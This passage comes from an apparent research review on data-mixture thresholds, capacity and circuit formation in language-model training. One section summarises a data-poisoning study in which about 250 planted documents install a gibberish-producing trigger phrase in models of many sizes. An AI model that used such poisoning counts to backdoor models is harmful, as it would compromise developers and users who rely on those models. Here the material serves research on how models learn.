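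If capacity were the only factor, however, the best training mixture would always have the same proportions as the target text, and experiments contradict this. Dai and Zheng therefore added a term for how much data the model has seen from each dataset, which reduced the error to 1.53 per cent. Gu and colleagues' ideal learner has no such term. Dai and Zheng's results support the idea of competition for capacity, but they are about smooth changes in average loss and do not test for thresholds.

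### Count or fraction?

In the biography experiments, 400 exposures were enough at one mixing ratio and useless at another. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a different kind of pattern and found that about the same number of examples was enough even when they made up a much smaller share of the data. Their training data included a few documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. In models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not, although the 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

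These runs alone do not contradict the power law for facts. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so a threshold fraction proportional to M^(−(α+1)) corresponds to a count proportional to M^(−α). With the exponents of Gu and colleagues, the required count would fall by only about 40 to 60 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. An experiment that compared 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a change of that size.

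Other runs separate the effects of count and fraction more clearly. Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The same number of documents had a similar effect in both, whereas a fixed threshold fraction would have required four times as many in the longer runs. They also continued training a model with 6.9 billion weights, using fractions from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on the number of documents seen.

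A plausible explanation is that the two experiments reach different limits. The gibberish response is a single rule that takes up little capacity, while the biographies contain over a million separate facts. At the threshold for 70 million weights, each biography made up about 0.00009 per cent of the training tokens. The 250 documents made up a larger share even of the largest model's training tokens, and that model's capacity threshold should be hundreds of times lower. Capacity was therefore probably not the limit, and the model only needed enough examples to learn the rule. This is the data-limited case of the quantization model, with τ between 100 and 250.

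On this view, a model learns a pattern only if the pattern appears often enough in total and makes up a large enough share of the data to justify the capacity needed to store it. For a model of fixed size, training for longer helps with the first requirement but not the second.

### Is storing facts circuit formation?

A circuit carries out a computation, whereas a biography is a list of arbitrary values. Recalling it still requires a circuit. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this circuit in an eight-layer transformer trained only on invented biographies. Earlier research had identified its main steps:

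1. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a person's name at the position of the last one.
2. Feedforward blocks use the full name to look up what they have stored about the person.
3. Attention in a late layer selects the attribute that the sentence asks for and passes it to the output.

The network first learned how common each attribute value was. It then stayed on a plateau, with no knowledge of individuals, before recall began to improve. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

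To find out what happened during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a network's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on new networks trained from scratch. Patterns from later in the plateau led to faster learning, and networks given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau themselves. Patterns from the first thousand steps worked worse than those of an untrained network, because they placed attention on words that indicated the type of attribute and too little on the name.

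Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to how the error signal travels back through the network. Until the late attention step works, the signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace spreads over many irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name, where the feedforward blocks use it to store the fact. Each improvement in attention therefore speeds up storage. Better storage may also speed up attention, as in the toy model of sparse attention, but the experiment with imposed attention patterns does not test this.

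Learning facts therefore involves one shared circuit, which forms during a plateau, and many separate entries that the network adds afterwards. The models of Gu and colleagues learned nothing at low mixing ratios, and in the runs where every biography was equally common, either the recall circuit or the entries could have been missing. In a test with 100 groups of biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the same model recalled the common biographies and failed on the rare ones, although all of them used the same sentence templates. That model must already have had a working recall circuit, so the threshold in that test applied to the entries.

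The two parts may also respond differently to model size. Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the distribution of the data than on the size of the model. Including a few very common individuals in the data shortened the plateau, which is another case of repetition speeding up the formation of a circuit. The frequency threshold for entries falls steeply as models get larger.

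Gu and colleagues also tested a skill that memorisation cannot explain. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, then mixed the collection into web text. In a typical run, the model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems and still solved 60 per cent of new ones, so it had learned a procedure. Accuracy again showed thresholds in both the mixing ratio and model size.

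A second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, showed the same pattern. A model with 70 million weights reached 60 per cent accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of about 10^60 possible inputs.

These two tasks resemble circuit formation in the other cases more closely, but the knapsack argument explains them less well. Its proof concerns long lists of independent facts, whereas comparing numbers should need very little capacity. A plateau that outlasts the training run would also produce the same apparent threshold. Varying the ratio while holding the number of examples constant, as Gu and colleagues did for biographies, would help distinguish the two explanations.

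Dong's experiments show that a circuit can require a minimum concentration of relevant training data for reasons other than model capacity. Dong continued training small Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. The models learned to continue such passages in all ten runs above a certain concentration and in none of the twelve below it. Models that trained on plain text for too long before seeing the repeated passages never learned to continue them. Resetting the weights that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to restored the ability to learn this skill in all six attempts, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy did not help in any of six. The reset changed neither the model's size nor its data, so a capacity calculation would have given the same result before and after.
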